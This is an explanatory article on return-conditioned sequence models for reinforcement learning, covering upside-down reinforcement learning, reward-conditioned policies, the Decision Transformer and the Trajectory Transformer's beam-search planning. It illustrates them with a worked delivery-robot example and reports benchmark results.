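# Return-conditioned sequence models: controlling an agent by predicting its actions

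## What does it mean to control an agent by prediction?

Return-conditioned sequence models choose an agent's actions by predicting them. The agent can be anything that acts step by step and receives a score, such as a robot, a program that plays a video game or a simulated walker. Engineers train the model on a log of past behaviour, good and bad, with each stretch labelled by a number for how well it turned out. They then give the model a high number and have the agent take the actions the model predicts for that number. Upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (2021) work this way. The Trajectory Transformer, which appeared in the same month as the Decision Transformer, makes a similar kind of prediction and adds a search through possible futures.

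Return-conditioned sequence models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect reward. They try to avoid the field's usual method, in which the learner estimates how good its current way of acting is and then changes it.

### Three trips by a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer on the far side of a canal. It can go around by the market and over a fixed road, or head straight for a lifting bridge. The robot loses a point for each minute of travel and gains 20 points when it reaches the customer's door. Its operator has the logs of three trips.

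| Trip | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | go to the market | −4 | 11 |
| 1 | market | take the road | −5 + 20 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | depot | go to the bridge | −2 | 15 |
| 2 | bridge | cross | −3 + 20 = 17 | 17 |
| 3 | depot | go to the bridge | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | bridge | cross | −15 + 20 = 5 | 5 |

On trip 3 a boat came through after the robot had committed itself to the crossing, which then took 15 minutes instead of 3.

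The state describes the situation in which the agent has to choose, the action is what it chooses, and the reward is the number that follows. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode, which here is one trip. Its return is the sum of all its rewards, so the three trips have returns of 11, 15 and 3. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards. On trip 2 it is 15 in the depot and 17 by the bridge, because by then the sum no longer includes the two lost points.

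A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. Suppose one dispatcher always sends the robot over the bridge, another always sends it by the market, and the first makes two-thirds of the decisions. The behaviour policy then picks the bridge two times in three, although neither dispatcher followed that policy.

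Trips 2 and 3 contain the same actions, but their returns differ by 12 points. An environment where this can happen is stochastic, and luck is the part of a return that comes from chance events in the environment rather than the agent's choices. Because of luck, reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected return, the average over the possible chance outcomes. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. In these logs, setting off for the bridge has a value of 9 (the mean of 15 and 3) and setting off for the market has a value of 11, but three trips are far too few to establish how often the bridge goes up.

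The operator could send the robot out another fifty times to find out, but offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow new trials. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting where the learner has only a fixed, limited set of trajectories from arbitrary policies. It calls this harder than the ordinary setting because the agent can no longer explore.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy

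Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values, compute a policy gradient, or do both (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019, *Reward-Conditioned Policies*). Value estimation works backwards from later states to earlier ones. In the robot's logs, the return from the market is 15 points, and the return from the bridge averages 11, the mean of 17 and 5. One step earlier, the market route is worth −4 + 15 = 11 and the bridge route −2 + 11 = 9. This backward calculation is dynamic programming, and Q-learning does a version of it from sampled experience. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards the market. The new policy may pass through other states and act differently in them, so the old values no longer describe it. The algorithm therefore estimates the values again, changes the policy again, and repeats until nothing improves. A policy gradient method can skip the table of values. It runs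 the current policy, adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that preceded high returns more probable, and repeats with the new policy.

Both routes include measuring how well the current policy is doing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines "prediction" as estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, and "control" as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore already involves a lot of prediction, but it predicts returns. In upside-down reinforcement learning, described in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), the network instead receives the reward as an input, in the form of a command to obtain a given amount within a given time, and outputs actions.

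Researchers had practical reasons to move away from the usual loop. In bootstrapping, an algorithm learns one value from its own estimate of the next, so errors can spread backwards through the whole calculation. Chen and colleagues count bootstrapping as one part of the "deadly triad" that can make training unstable. Offline data makes this worse because if the algorithm overrates an action that never appears in the log, it gets no new experience to correct the error. Many algorithms also discount rewards, shrinking them more the further they lie in the future. Schmidhuber objects that this distorts the problem the agent was meant to solve.

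### How a sequence model learns

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models do this with fragments of words, called tokens. To train a sequence model on the robot's trips, an engineer writes each trip as a sequence: depot, go to the bridge, −2, bridge, cross, 17. At every position, the model receives the actual items so far and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next item.

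This procedure is called teacher forcing. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, use it to train the Trajectory Transformer and credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989). The "teacher" is the log, because during training the model makes each prediction from the recorded history instead of its own earlier predictions. Suppose a half-trained model predicts that the robot will go from the depot to the bridge, but in the log it goes to the market. The model is penalized for the error, and its next prediction starts from the market. Janner and colleagues penalize errors in each component of the state, each component of the action, and the reward, all conditional on what came before. Chen and colleagues penalize the Decision Transformer only for errors in its actions.

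No robot moves during training. The loss measures how far the model's predictions differ from the log, so a late delivery adds nothing to it if the model predicted the delay. Given no further information, a model that learned the three trips perfectly would leave the depot for the bridge with probability two thirds. Such a model imitates the behaviour policy, and there is no reason to expect it to deliver parcels faster than the dispatchers did.

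Supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers attached, seems unable to go further. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam et al., 2019) explains that a reinforcement learner, unlike a supervised one, finds out only how useful its action was, and a score of 11 is not enough to work out what the best action would have been. The paper quotes Barto and Dietterich (2004) on turning a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this."

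Return conditioning avoids this obstacle by changing what counts as the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that an action with a mediocre outcome is a correct example of how to get a mediocre outcome. Trip 3, for instance, is a correct example of how to score 3. If the engineer writes the return-to-go before the state in each line, the model learns which actions went with which returns. Given a target return of 11 at the depot, it predicts "go to the market". Given a target of 15, it predicts "go to the bridge", although the market earns more on average in these logs.

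### Two meanings of "closed loop"

During training the next state comes from the log, but on the street it comes from the robot's actual surroundings. After every action, the Decision Transformer's program reads the new state and reward, subtracts the reward from the target, and then predicts the next action. Srivastava and colleagues update their command in the same way at each step. Janner and colleagues describe a controller that predicts a whole sequence, carries out its first action, and then predicts again from the state the agent has reached.

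All these agents run in closed loop, meaning that they choose each action after observing the result of the last. An open-loop controller instead settles its actions in advance and carries them out whatever happens, like a washing machine on a timer. Suppose a robot plans to cross a bridge that is closed for repairs. Under open-loop control it would drive at the barrier, but under closed-loop control it can observe the barrier as part of its new state and turn back, provided that the model learned something about barriers from its training data.

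Closed-loop optimisation changes the policy itself according to the measured or estimated consequences of its actions. Suppose the operator requests 15 points every morning for a hundred mornings, and the bridge goes up as often as in the three logs. The robot goes to the bridge each time and averages 9, even though it watches the road carefully on every trip. A trained Decision Transformer has no step that would use this average to make it choose the bridge less often. Its parameters are fixed, and its training never compared an average of 9 with an average of 11.

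Offline versions of Q-learning also learn from a fixed log, with no further contact with the world, yet they estimate what their own candidate policy would earn and revise it accordingly. The fixed log therefore does not explain why a return-conditioned model skips this step. The estimates may be wrong, so offline Q-learning methods usually make them deliberately pessimistic or penalise straying from the recorded behaviour. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their model can do without these safeguards because it never optimises against a learned function, and so cannot exploit errors in one. Skipping the step can help if the estimates would have been bad, but otherwise it discards information that could have improved the model's choices.

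The Trajectory Transformer is a more borderline case. It predicts rewards and returns-to-go and uses them to choose actions. But, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge, those returns-to-go reflect the behaviour policy that collected the data and generally differ from what the new, reward-seeking agent will obtain. For the hardest tasks, they use a better value function obtained by dynamic programming.

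The 2019 methods are a mixed case because they did not learn from a fixed log. Srivastava and colleagues train the network on stored episodes, command it to achieve high returns, add the resulting episodes to the store and train again. The store keeps only the best episodes so far, up to a set number, and the new commands specify returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. Their basic agent neither predicts values nor explicitly maximises them, but its results affect its later behaviour by determining which episodes stay and which returns are requested. This is closed-loop optimisation, though in a crude form because it ranks episodes individually. If the store had room for only two of the robot's trips, it would keep trip 2 and drop trip 3, losing the evidence that the bridge sometimes goes up.

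### Planning

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines planning broadly, as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, where a model is anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond. A narrower definition is more useful for telling these systems apart, in which planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. A robot that plans its route predicts what will follow from each of at least two candidate routes and ranks the predictions. For example, it might predict that the bridge route will take either 5 or 17 minutes, about equally often, and that the market route will take 9. It takes the market route because the bridge route averages about 11 minutes.

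The Decision Transformer takes a target return, a state and some history, and outputs an action. The standard version does not predict the next state or the return, so it is not built to compare the outcomes of different actions. Chen and colleagues tried having it predict states and returns as well and found no gain in performance. Janner and colleagues sample candidate action sequences, use their model to predict the effects, and select the sequence with the highest predicted reward. They liken this to a "fairly simple-looking model-based planning algorithm". A large enough network might still learn to weigh alternatives internally while making a single prediction, but the evidence for that would have to come from its behavior or from examining its workings.

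Planning is independent of both loops. A navigator can compare every route in the city before setting off, then follow the best one blindfolded. It can also replan at each corner using a forecast that is wrong about a bridge, and the forecast will stay wrong if nobody corrects it.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the transformers

The idea of relabelling experience in hindsight, treating whatever the agent reached as its goal, predates these systems. Srivastava and colleagues trace it to work by Kaelbling in 1993, which Andrychowicz and others revived in 2017 within conventional reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber dates the earliest draft of his report to December 2017 and its first version to 5 December 2019. The companion paper by Srivastava and colleagues, also from December 2019, reported the first experiments, in which the method matched or beat traditional baselines on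 some tasks.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a closely related algorithm in the same month. They also alternated supervised training with collecting new episodes, and they tried two labels, the return and the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the average for its state. The advantage worked better but required them to fit a value function. They reported a significant gap between their approach and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

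The two transformers followed in June 2021, each citing the other as concurrent work. A transformer is the network architecture behind modern language models; it can draw directly on any earlier token within its window when it predicts the next. Chen and colleagues wrote that their method differed from its predecessors in practice mainly in the architecture and in how much history the model receives. They said that with the history cut to a single step, their method would be closest to that of Kumar and colleagues. They changed the motivation from supervised learning to sequence modelling, which had scaled well with language.

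The setting also changed, which mattered more for control. The 2019 systems gathered their own episodes during training, whereas both transformers learned from fixed logs, without the earlier crude outer loop. Any improvement on the recorded behaviour therefore had to come from requesting a high return or, in the Trajectory Transformer, from search.

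## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer turn a requested return into an action?

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the request is a command that specifies a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has to collect that return. For the delivery robot at its depot, a command could be "fifteen points in two steps." A new agent has no examples of obeyed commands, so the engineer makes them from whatever the agent happened to do.

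### Turning a log into commands and answers

Any stretch of a trajectory fulfils some command. The engineer picks a first and a last step, adds up the rewards from one to the other, counts the steps, and treats the first action as the correct answer. The robot's three trips contain nine stretches, two of which give the same example:

| State | Command | Correct answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
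| depot | −4 in one step | go to the market | trip 1 |
| depot | 11 in two steps | go to the market | trip 1 |
| market | 15 in one step | take the road | trip 1 |
| depot | −2 in one step | go to the bridge | trips 2 and 3 |
| depot | 15 in two steps | go to the bridge | trip 2 |
| bridge | 17 in one step | cross | trip 2 |
| depot | 3 in two steps | go to the bridge | trip 3 |
| bridge | 5 in one step | cross | trip 3 |

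Each stretch of a trajectory provides an example, and a trajectory of T steps contains T(T + 1)/2 stretches. Schmidhuber calculates that a single 1000-step trial yields roughly half a million examples.

The horizon can change which action fits a requested return. In a toy environment that Srivastava and colleagues describe, one action earns 1 point in one step, while another earns 2 points and then leads to a loss of 1, for a total of 1 point in two steps. A command for 1 point with no horizon would leave both actions open.

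Srivastava and colleagues call the mapping from a state and a command to an action the behaviour function. With few enough states, an engineer can compute it by counting:

B(a, s, dʳ, dʰ) = Nₐ(s, dʳ, dʰ) / N(s, dʳ, dʰ)

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s and earn exactly dʳ in dʰ steps, and Nₐ is the number of those that begin with action a. For "−2 in one step" at the depot, both counts are 2, so the bridge gets a probability of 1. For "16 in two steps", both counts are zero, so the probability is undefined. The same happens with any request for a higher return than the log contains, and with nearly every request when the states are camera images or joint angles, which hardly ever repeat exactly.

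A neural network receives the state and the command, and training raises the probability that it gives to the recorded action. Srivastava and colleagues hope the network will generalise to new commands, much as a ball player who has made a few hits at different strengths can guess that a faster ball needs a harder hit. But the network will also output an action for "16 in two steps" even if no route earns 16, and nothing in the supervised training reveals the mistake. The agent has to act in the environment to discover it.

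### The training loop

The settings that Srivastava and colleagues tuned for LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down on a pad, give an idea of the proportions:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes with random actions and stores them.
2. The network trains for 150 updates, each on 768 examples from the store, which keeps the 600 best episodes so far.
3. The program takes the 100 best episodes. Their average length becomes the new horizon, and their average return plus up to one standard deviation, chosen at random, becomes the new desired return.
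4. The agent plays 20 episodes under such commands and adds them to the store. Training then returns to step 2.

During an episode, the agent samples each action from the network's probabilities. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the desired return and reduces the horizon by one. For simplicity, the experiments used only training segments that run to the end of an episode.

The agent improves partly because the network extrapolates to returns slightly beyond those in its data, and partly because randomly sampled actions sometimes earn more than the requested return. The mix varies by task. For Swimmer, a simulated three-link robot in a viscous fluid, the tuned number of top episodes in step 3 was one. A single episode has no spread, so the requested return was the best so far, and any improvement had to come from random variation or from the network exceeding the requested return.

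Subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return. In LunarLander, after many penalties, the desired return may be higher than any agent could earn from that position. Srivastava and colleagues therefore cap it during evaluation at an estimate of the maximum possible return.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that ordinary networks often ignored the command. If the engineer just appends the command's two numbers to the state, the network can lower its loss quite well by predicting the usual action for each state, especially early on, when the episodes are much alike. They got better results with networks in which the command scales the internal signals or sets some of the weights. Kumar and colleagues made a similar change to their network, and its results also clearly improved.

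Schmidhuber also proposes commands that the first experiments did not include, such as "more than this much reward". To train the agent on this command, the engineer labels a stretch of experience with a half, three-quarters or seven-eighths of the reward it actually earned and sets a flag that marks the number as a minimum. The operator can then ask for more than a given reward without specifying the exact amount.

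### The first results

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agent with standard algorithms on four tasks, with 20 training runs each. DQN is a neural-network form of Q-learning; A2C, TRPO and PPO are policy gradient methods; DDPG learns a value function and a policy for continuous actions. The paper presents learning curves instead of final scores, so the comparison mostly shows how the algorithms rank.

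| Task | Counts as solved at | Compared with | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 200 | DQN, A2C | solved; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodging fireballs, from screen images) | 750 | DQN, A2C | comfortably ahead of both |
| Swimmer | 360 | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum (balancing two linked poles on a cart) | 9100 | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | much slower; most runs reached the maximum of about 9300, some never did |

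These are modest tasks, and Srivastava and colleagues describe them as solved problems. When they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down badly or failed. Among the standard algorithms, only A2C did well on the delayed LunarLander, and only in a version that adds up rewards over 20 steps, with very few of the settings they tried. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved. The timing of rewards matters little to this method because it labels each action with the total reward up to the end of the episode.

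They also tested whether agents achieve the returns requested of them. One trained LunarLander agent, given a range of desired returns and 100 episodes for each, obtained returns that correlated with the requests at about 0.98. It could still land badly when given a low request, although most of its later training data came from good landings. Another agent, trained on the delayed-reward version, earned over 200 for almost any request and did worse only when the request was very low. The same training with a different random seed produced an agent that did follow the requests. In TakeCover, where monsters appear and shoot at random, higher requests mostly widened the spread of returns without raising the average.

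### Commands for a chancy environment

Srivastava and colleagues chose their evaluation commands assuming that the agent can repeat a return it has already achieved. They note that this assumption fails in arbitrarily stochastic environments and leave the problem to future work. Schmidhuber proposes two ways to address it.

The first is to put expected rewards into the command. The program keeps a running average of the reward for each action in each state and labels a trajectory with the sum of these averages rather than the rewards the agent actually received. In the robot's logs, crossing the bridge earns 11 on average, so trips 2 and 3 both get the label 9. Trip 1 keeps its 11, so the market now has the highest label in the log.

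This works because, in those trips, chance affected only the reward. Suppose the robot sees on arrival whether the bridge is up, and the log records "bridge up" and "bridge down" as two different states. Crossing then averages 17 in one state and 5 in the other, and the labels are again 15 and 3. For environments where chance also affects the next state, Schmidhuber would compute the expected totals by dynamic programming. He concedes that this "essentially adopts central aspects" of traditional reinforcement learning, which upside-down reinforcement learning was supposed to replace.

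The second proposal is to give the network a unique code for the current time step, so that it can tie a lucky reward to the moment when it happened. But the agent will always act at a moment that is not in the log. Schmidhuber says the network would have to learn when exact times matter and when to ignore them, and he relies on its ability to generalise for this.

### Reward-conditioned policies

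Kumar and colleagues reached almost the same loop from a conventional starting point. They look for the policy with the highest return among those whose trajectories stay close to the ones already gathered. If p(τ, Z) is the probability of a trajectory τ with return Z in the existing data, the best answer is proportional to p(τ, Z) · exp(Z/β), where a smaller β allows a larger move away from the data. This expression splits in two:

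p*(τ | Z) ∝ p(τ | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p(Z) · exp(Z/β)

Under the first line, the policy imitates the recorded trajectories that earned Z, which is ordinary supervised learning. Under the second, high values of Z become more common as targets. All the improvement therefore comes from the choice of which Z to request. To get from whole trajectories to single actions, Kumar and colleagues assume that the environment behaves the same way whatever the value of Z. This holds if the environment is deterministic. In a stochastic environment, the trajectories with a high Z include more than their share of good luck, which the agent cannot imitate.

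Unlike upside-down reinforcement learning, their algorithm has no horizon, discounts later rewards, and stores the latest 100,000 steps, good or bad, instead of the best episodes. The version that uses returns also draws one target at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed. Srivastava and colleagues criticise the fixed target. In a task that gives 1 point per step, late states appear in the training data only with low returns-to-go, but the running agent still has its high initial target when it reaches them.

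A second version replaces the return with the advantage, which here is the return that followed the action minus the average return from that state. The returns from the depot are 11, 15 and 3, which average about 9.7, so the three departures have advantages of about 1.3, 5.3 and −6.7. The advantage has the same meaning in every state, which is how much better or worse than usual the return was. The agent draws a new target at each step. Luck still affects the advantage, because the highest one belongs to the trip on which the bridge happened to stay down.

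The advantage version beat the return version on all four tasks that Kumar and colleagues used to compare learning algorithms. On LunarLander it scored 238, against the roughly 150 they cite for upside-down reinforcement learning. That comparison is out of date, since the revised paper by Srivastava and colleagues has their agent above 200, and they warn that small differences in code make scores from different studies hard to compare. The results on fixed logs are more telling. Trained only on a million recorded steps from a half-trained policy, the advantage version outperformed that policy, while the return version did about as well as plain imitation.

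### The Decision Transformer's sequence

The Decision Transformer works from fixed logs and uses the plain return all the same. What Chen and colleagues add is history. They write a trajectory as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

where R̂ is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. They use returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on what the operator wants to happen next, and past rewards do not contain that information. The order matters too. A mask hides all later tokens from each position, so at the position of s₂ the network has access to the requested return and the state but not to the action it must predict.

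The Decision Transformer receives the last K steps as 3K tokens, three per step. K is 20 for the simulated walking robots, 30 for most of the Atari video games and 50 for Pong. A separate layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector of the same size, and the same code for the time is added to all three tokens of a step. The loss covers only the actions. For discrete actions, such as buttons, the network outputs probabilities, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, it outputs a single value and is trained on the squared error.

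Schmidhuber uses an obstacle to illustrate a known weakness of squared error. If half the successful runs passed it on the left (steering angle 0) and half on the right (angle 1), a network trained on squared error learns the average, 0.5, and steers into the obstacle. Giving the network a long history may help, since the last few steps often show which way the run is heading.

Chen and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the history matters because a log mixes many policies, and the network can use the recent past to identify which one it is continuing. When they cut K to 1, the score fell from 106 to 2.5 on Pong and from 268 to 74 on Breakout, but barely changed on Qbert. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and a professional player 100. They had expected the latest state to be nearly enough, because each state already includes several video frames.

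### A three-step episode

Suppose the road from the market now has a junction. A logged trip went from the depot to the market, on to the junction and then to the customer. Its rewards were −4, −3 and 18 (−2 + 20), for a return of 11. With K = 3, the training sequence has nine tokens: 11, depot, go to the market; 15, market, take the road; 18, junction, turn left.

The operator now requests 11. This time traffic is heavy, and the first leg takes 6 minutes instead of 4.

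| Step | Target | State | Predicted action | Reward | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | depot | go to the market | −6 | 11 + 6 = 17 |
| 2 | 17 | market | take the road | −3 | 17 + 3 = 20 |
| 3 | 20 | junction | turn left | 18 | 20 − 18 = 2 |

The robot earns 9, so the target ends at 2, the amount by which it fell short. At every step the rewards so far and the remaining target add up to 11, so an early delay raises the target later. In the logged trip, the return-to-go at the market was 15, and now the target is 17. If other trips in the log earned 17 from the market by some faster street, the higher target helps by making that street more likely. If none did, the network is given a target that it never saw in that state during training. The loop that Chen and colleagues publish has no cap like the one for LunarLander.

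With K = 2, the tokens for the depot would drop out of the input at step 3. The lost minutes would still count, because they are part of the target of 20.

### Does the agent earn what the operator requests?

Someone has to choose the first target. Chen and colleagues based it on expert performance for the simulated robots, except for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where they found that half of expert performance worked better because the data contained relatively low returns. For Atari they used either about the best return in the data or about five times as much. (In a small path-finding demonstration, they let the model propose its own target.)

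They then varied the target return widely and plotted it against the average return the agent obtained. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On some Atari games, including Seaquest, they requested returns higher than any in the data, and they take the results as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

Requesting a return far above any in the logs does not always help. On Qbert the opening target was also about five times the best recorded return, yet the agent did no better than the same network trained without any return input. The logs in this test were also favourable because they came from agents that were still learning, so they contained both clumsy and skilled play to match a wide range of requests. A log from one steady policy would contain a much narrower range. The plots also show averages, which would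 not reveal the growing spread that Srivastava and colleagues saw in TakeCover.

The target is perhaps more a setting that engineers tune than a literal request. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list initial targets of 7200 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 12,000 for HalfCheetah, double the values Chen and colleagues used. They say that engineers generally set the target above the highest return possible in theory, and that performance suffers if it is too high or too low.

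### Other ways to feed in the return

Wang and colleagues object to giving the return-to-go its own token, because it is a single number but takes as much computation as a state, which may hold dozens. A transformer compares each token with the others, so computation grows with the square of the sequence length. For a context of K timesteps, dropping the return tokens shortens the input from 3K to 2K tokens and cuts the computation from about 9K² to 4K², or to 5K² if the return enters through an attention layer.

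They call the result SlimDT, and they tried three ways of mixing the return into the states. The simplest expands the return into a longer vector and attaches it to the state. The second uses the return to scale and shift the state's representation. Both give each state only the target for its own step. The third adds an attention layer that lets each state use all the targets in the window. Scaling and shifting worked best for the simulated walkers but failed on a set of robotic hand tasks, where rewards jump suddenly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sequence of targets records past rewards as well as the requested return. In the robot's episode, for instance, the targets 11, 17 and 20 imply rewards of −6 and −3.

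On nine walking and running datasets, SlimDT averages 82.6 and the Decision Transformer 76.2, where 100 is an expert's score. More than half of that gain comes from one Hopper dataset, and SlimDT scores slightly lower on one Walker dataset. On six robotic hand datasets, SlimDT averages 53.1 and the Decision Transformer 32.2. The 53.1 combines the best SlimDT variant for each dataset, but the best single variant averages 48.3, still a large improvement. The efficiency gain is easier to trust because it follows from the shorter sequence.

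In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) train a generator network that takes a command, the desired return, and outputs all the weights of a second network. The second network is an ordinary policy that receives states and outputs actions, without receiving the command.

This method applies hindsight to whole policies. The generator produces a policy, and the program adds random noise to its weights, runs it, and stores the weights with the return the policy actually obtained. Training then adjusts the generator to output those weights when given that return. This could reduce the problem of luck, since a program can run the same policy many times and use the average return as the label, whereas a stretch of a trajectory happens only once.

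Di Ventura and colleagues compared their method with DDPG and with GoGePo, an earlier policy generator that needs a second network to evaluate its policies. Their method matched GoGePo on Hopper, with an average return of 2070, and reached 300 on Swimmer, compared with GoGePo's 320. On a pendulum task, it reached the maximum of 1000 more slowly than both other methods. Requested and achieved returns agreed closely across the range, though final results varied more between runs than GoGePo's.

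The averaging problem from Schmidhuber's obstacle example can also occur when a generator produces policy weights. Two policies with very different weights can earn the same return, and training with squared error pushes the generator's output towards the mean of their weights, which may perform unlike either policy. Di Ventura and colleagues report that this rarely disrupted training. They suspect that the generator's initial weights keep it to one family of similar policies, so it seldom has to average two very different ones.

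## How does the Trajectory Transformer search for a plan?

Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer both need someone to choose a target return. The Trajectory Transformer can seek reward without one because it also predicts states and rewards, which lets a search program compare possible futures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Trajectory Transformer as closer to "a learned simulator plus planner" and the Decision Transformer as closer to a conditional policy.

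### From joint angles to tokens

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, but a joint angle can take any value within a range. Janner and colleagues therefore divide the range of each number into V intervals (100 in their experiments) and assign a token to each interval. If a state has N numbers and an action has M, each time step takes N + M + 1 tokens, the last of them for the reward, and a trajectory of T steps takes T(N + M + 1) tokens.

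For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the state has 11 numbers (its height, angles and speeds) and the action has 3 (the torque at each joint). With one more token for the reward, each step takes 11 + 3 + 1 = 15 tokens. An episode of 1000 steps takes 15,000 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the Decision Transformer, which uses three per step. For planning, Janner and colleagues add the return-to-go as a sixteenth token. The network reads at most five steps at a time, which is 80 tokens for Hopper.

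The paper tests two ways of dividing the range. Uniform tokens all have the same width, (max − min)/V, where V is the number of tokens. Quantile tokens each cover the same share of the recorded data, so with 100 tokens each one covers 1%. Suppose the delivery robot nearly always travels at between 0 and 2 metres per second, but a faulty sensor once recorded 100. Each uniform token is then 1 metre per second wide, and almost all the data falls into two of them. Quantile tokens divide the normal speeds finely, and the top one extends to the faulty reading. But uniform tokens preserve distances, since neighbouring tokens are equally far apart. Either way, the model cannot distinguish values that share a token, which limits its precision.

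Training maximises the probability of every recorded token, given the ones before it:

L(τ) = Σₜ [ Σᵢ log P(sₜⁱ | earlier numbers of sₜ, τ₍<ₜ₎) + Σⱼ log P(aₜʲ | earlier numbers of aₜ, sₜ, τ₍<ₜ₎) + log P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τ₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here sₜⁱ is the i-th number in the state at step t, aₜʲ is the j-th number in the action, rₜ is the reward, and τ₍<ₜ₎ is everything before step t. For Hopper, each step adds 11 terms for the state, 3 for the action and 1 for the reward.

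Predicting tokens avoids the averaging problem that squared error causes at an obstacle, because the network can give left and right a probability of one half each and almost nothing to the angles in between. It also predicts each number using the earlier ones from the same step, so it can learn that a left turn goes with braking the left wheel. The network is small, with four layers, and took 6 to 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

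### Beam search in text

The search program adapts beam search, a method for finding a probable sentence with a language model without checking every possible one. Suppose a sentence starts with "The parcel", and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and "has" a probability of 0.4. After "is", the most likely word is "late", at 0.3. After "has", it is "arrived", at 0.9. A program that always takes the most likely next word produces "The parcel is late", which has a probability of 0.15, and misses "The parcel has arrived", which has a probability of 0.36.

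A beam search of width two keeps both "is" and "has". It extends each with every word in the vocabulary, keeps the two most probable results, and repeats this until the sentences are long enough. Then it returns the most probable one.

Applying the same procedure to trajectories finds likely behaviour, which amounts to imitation. Janner and colleagues trained the model on logs from expert policies and reran this search at every step. The agent scored 104 on Hopper and 109 on Walker, where an expert scores 100. They call the result perhaps unsurprising, since simpler forms of imitation also do well on these logs.

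The search can also be for a plan that ends in a chosen state. The engineer puts that state at the front of the sequence, so every later prediction can depend on it. An agent that planned this way reached 94% of its goals on small grid maps with rooms and doors that it had not seen before.

### Ranking futures by reward

To find high-reward plans, Janner and colleagues rank candidates by predicted reward instead of probability. A reward token comes only once per step, so the program cannot rank candidates after every token. It first samples a complete transition (a state, an action, a reward and a return-to-go) according to the model's probabilities. It then searches over whole transitions the way a text program searches over words. Each candidate's score is the sum of its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return for the rest of the episode.

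Suppose the delivery robot is at the depot and has a log of many trips over fixed streets, so chance plays no part. The beam width is two, and the program samples three transitions:

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Predicted return afterwards | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| market | −4 | 14 | 10 | keep |
| station | −3 | 12 | 9 | keep |
| park | −1 | 8 | 7 | drop |

If the program ranked by immediate reward alone, the park would come first. It now samples two continuations for each candidate it kept:

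| Candidate | Predicted rewards so far | Predicted return afterwards | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| station, then tunnel | −3 − 2 = −5 | 17 | 12 | keep |
| market, then road | −4 − 3 = −7 | 18 | 11 | keep |
| market, then side street | −4 − 6 = −10 | 16 | 6 | drop |
| station, then avenue | −3 − 5 = −8 | 14 | 6 | drop |

The tunnel route has the highest score, so the robot takes the first action on that route, driving to the station, and searches again from there. With a beam width of one, the program would have kept only the market after the first round and never considered the tunnel.

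The published settings are much larger, with a beam width of 256 and a horizon of 15 steps. For Hopper, choosing a single action then requires predicting about 60,000 tokens. The program samples each number in an action from the 20 most likely of 100 tokens, and uses the most likely token for each number in the next state. Janner and colleagues say that choosing one action can take several seconds when the model reads a long history, which is too slow to control most physical systems in real time. In many of their tasks, a narrower beam and a shorter horizon worked equally well.

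When the same action can turn out well or badly, this ranking can favour lucky outcomes, as Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) show in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the actions come from the log's distribution

A conventional planner with a learned model can try any sequence of actions, including ones missing from the model's training data. If no dispatcher ever sent the robot into the canal, the log contains nothing about driving on water, and the model may wrongly predict that a straight line across takes one minute. This error raises the route's predicted reward, so a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward will find it. Janner and colleagues compare this to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an image classifier fail.

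The Trajectory Transformer samples actions from the same network that predicts states. After "depot", the network assigns almost no probability to "drive into the canal", so that action rarely enters the beam. Janner and colleagues argue that this bias toward likely actions makes explicit pessimism unnecessary.

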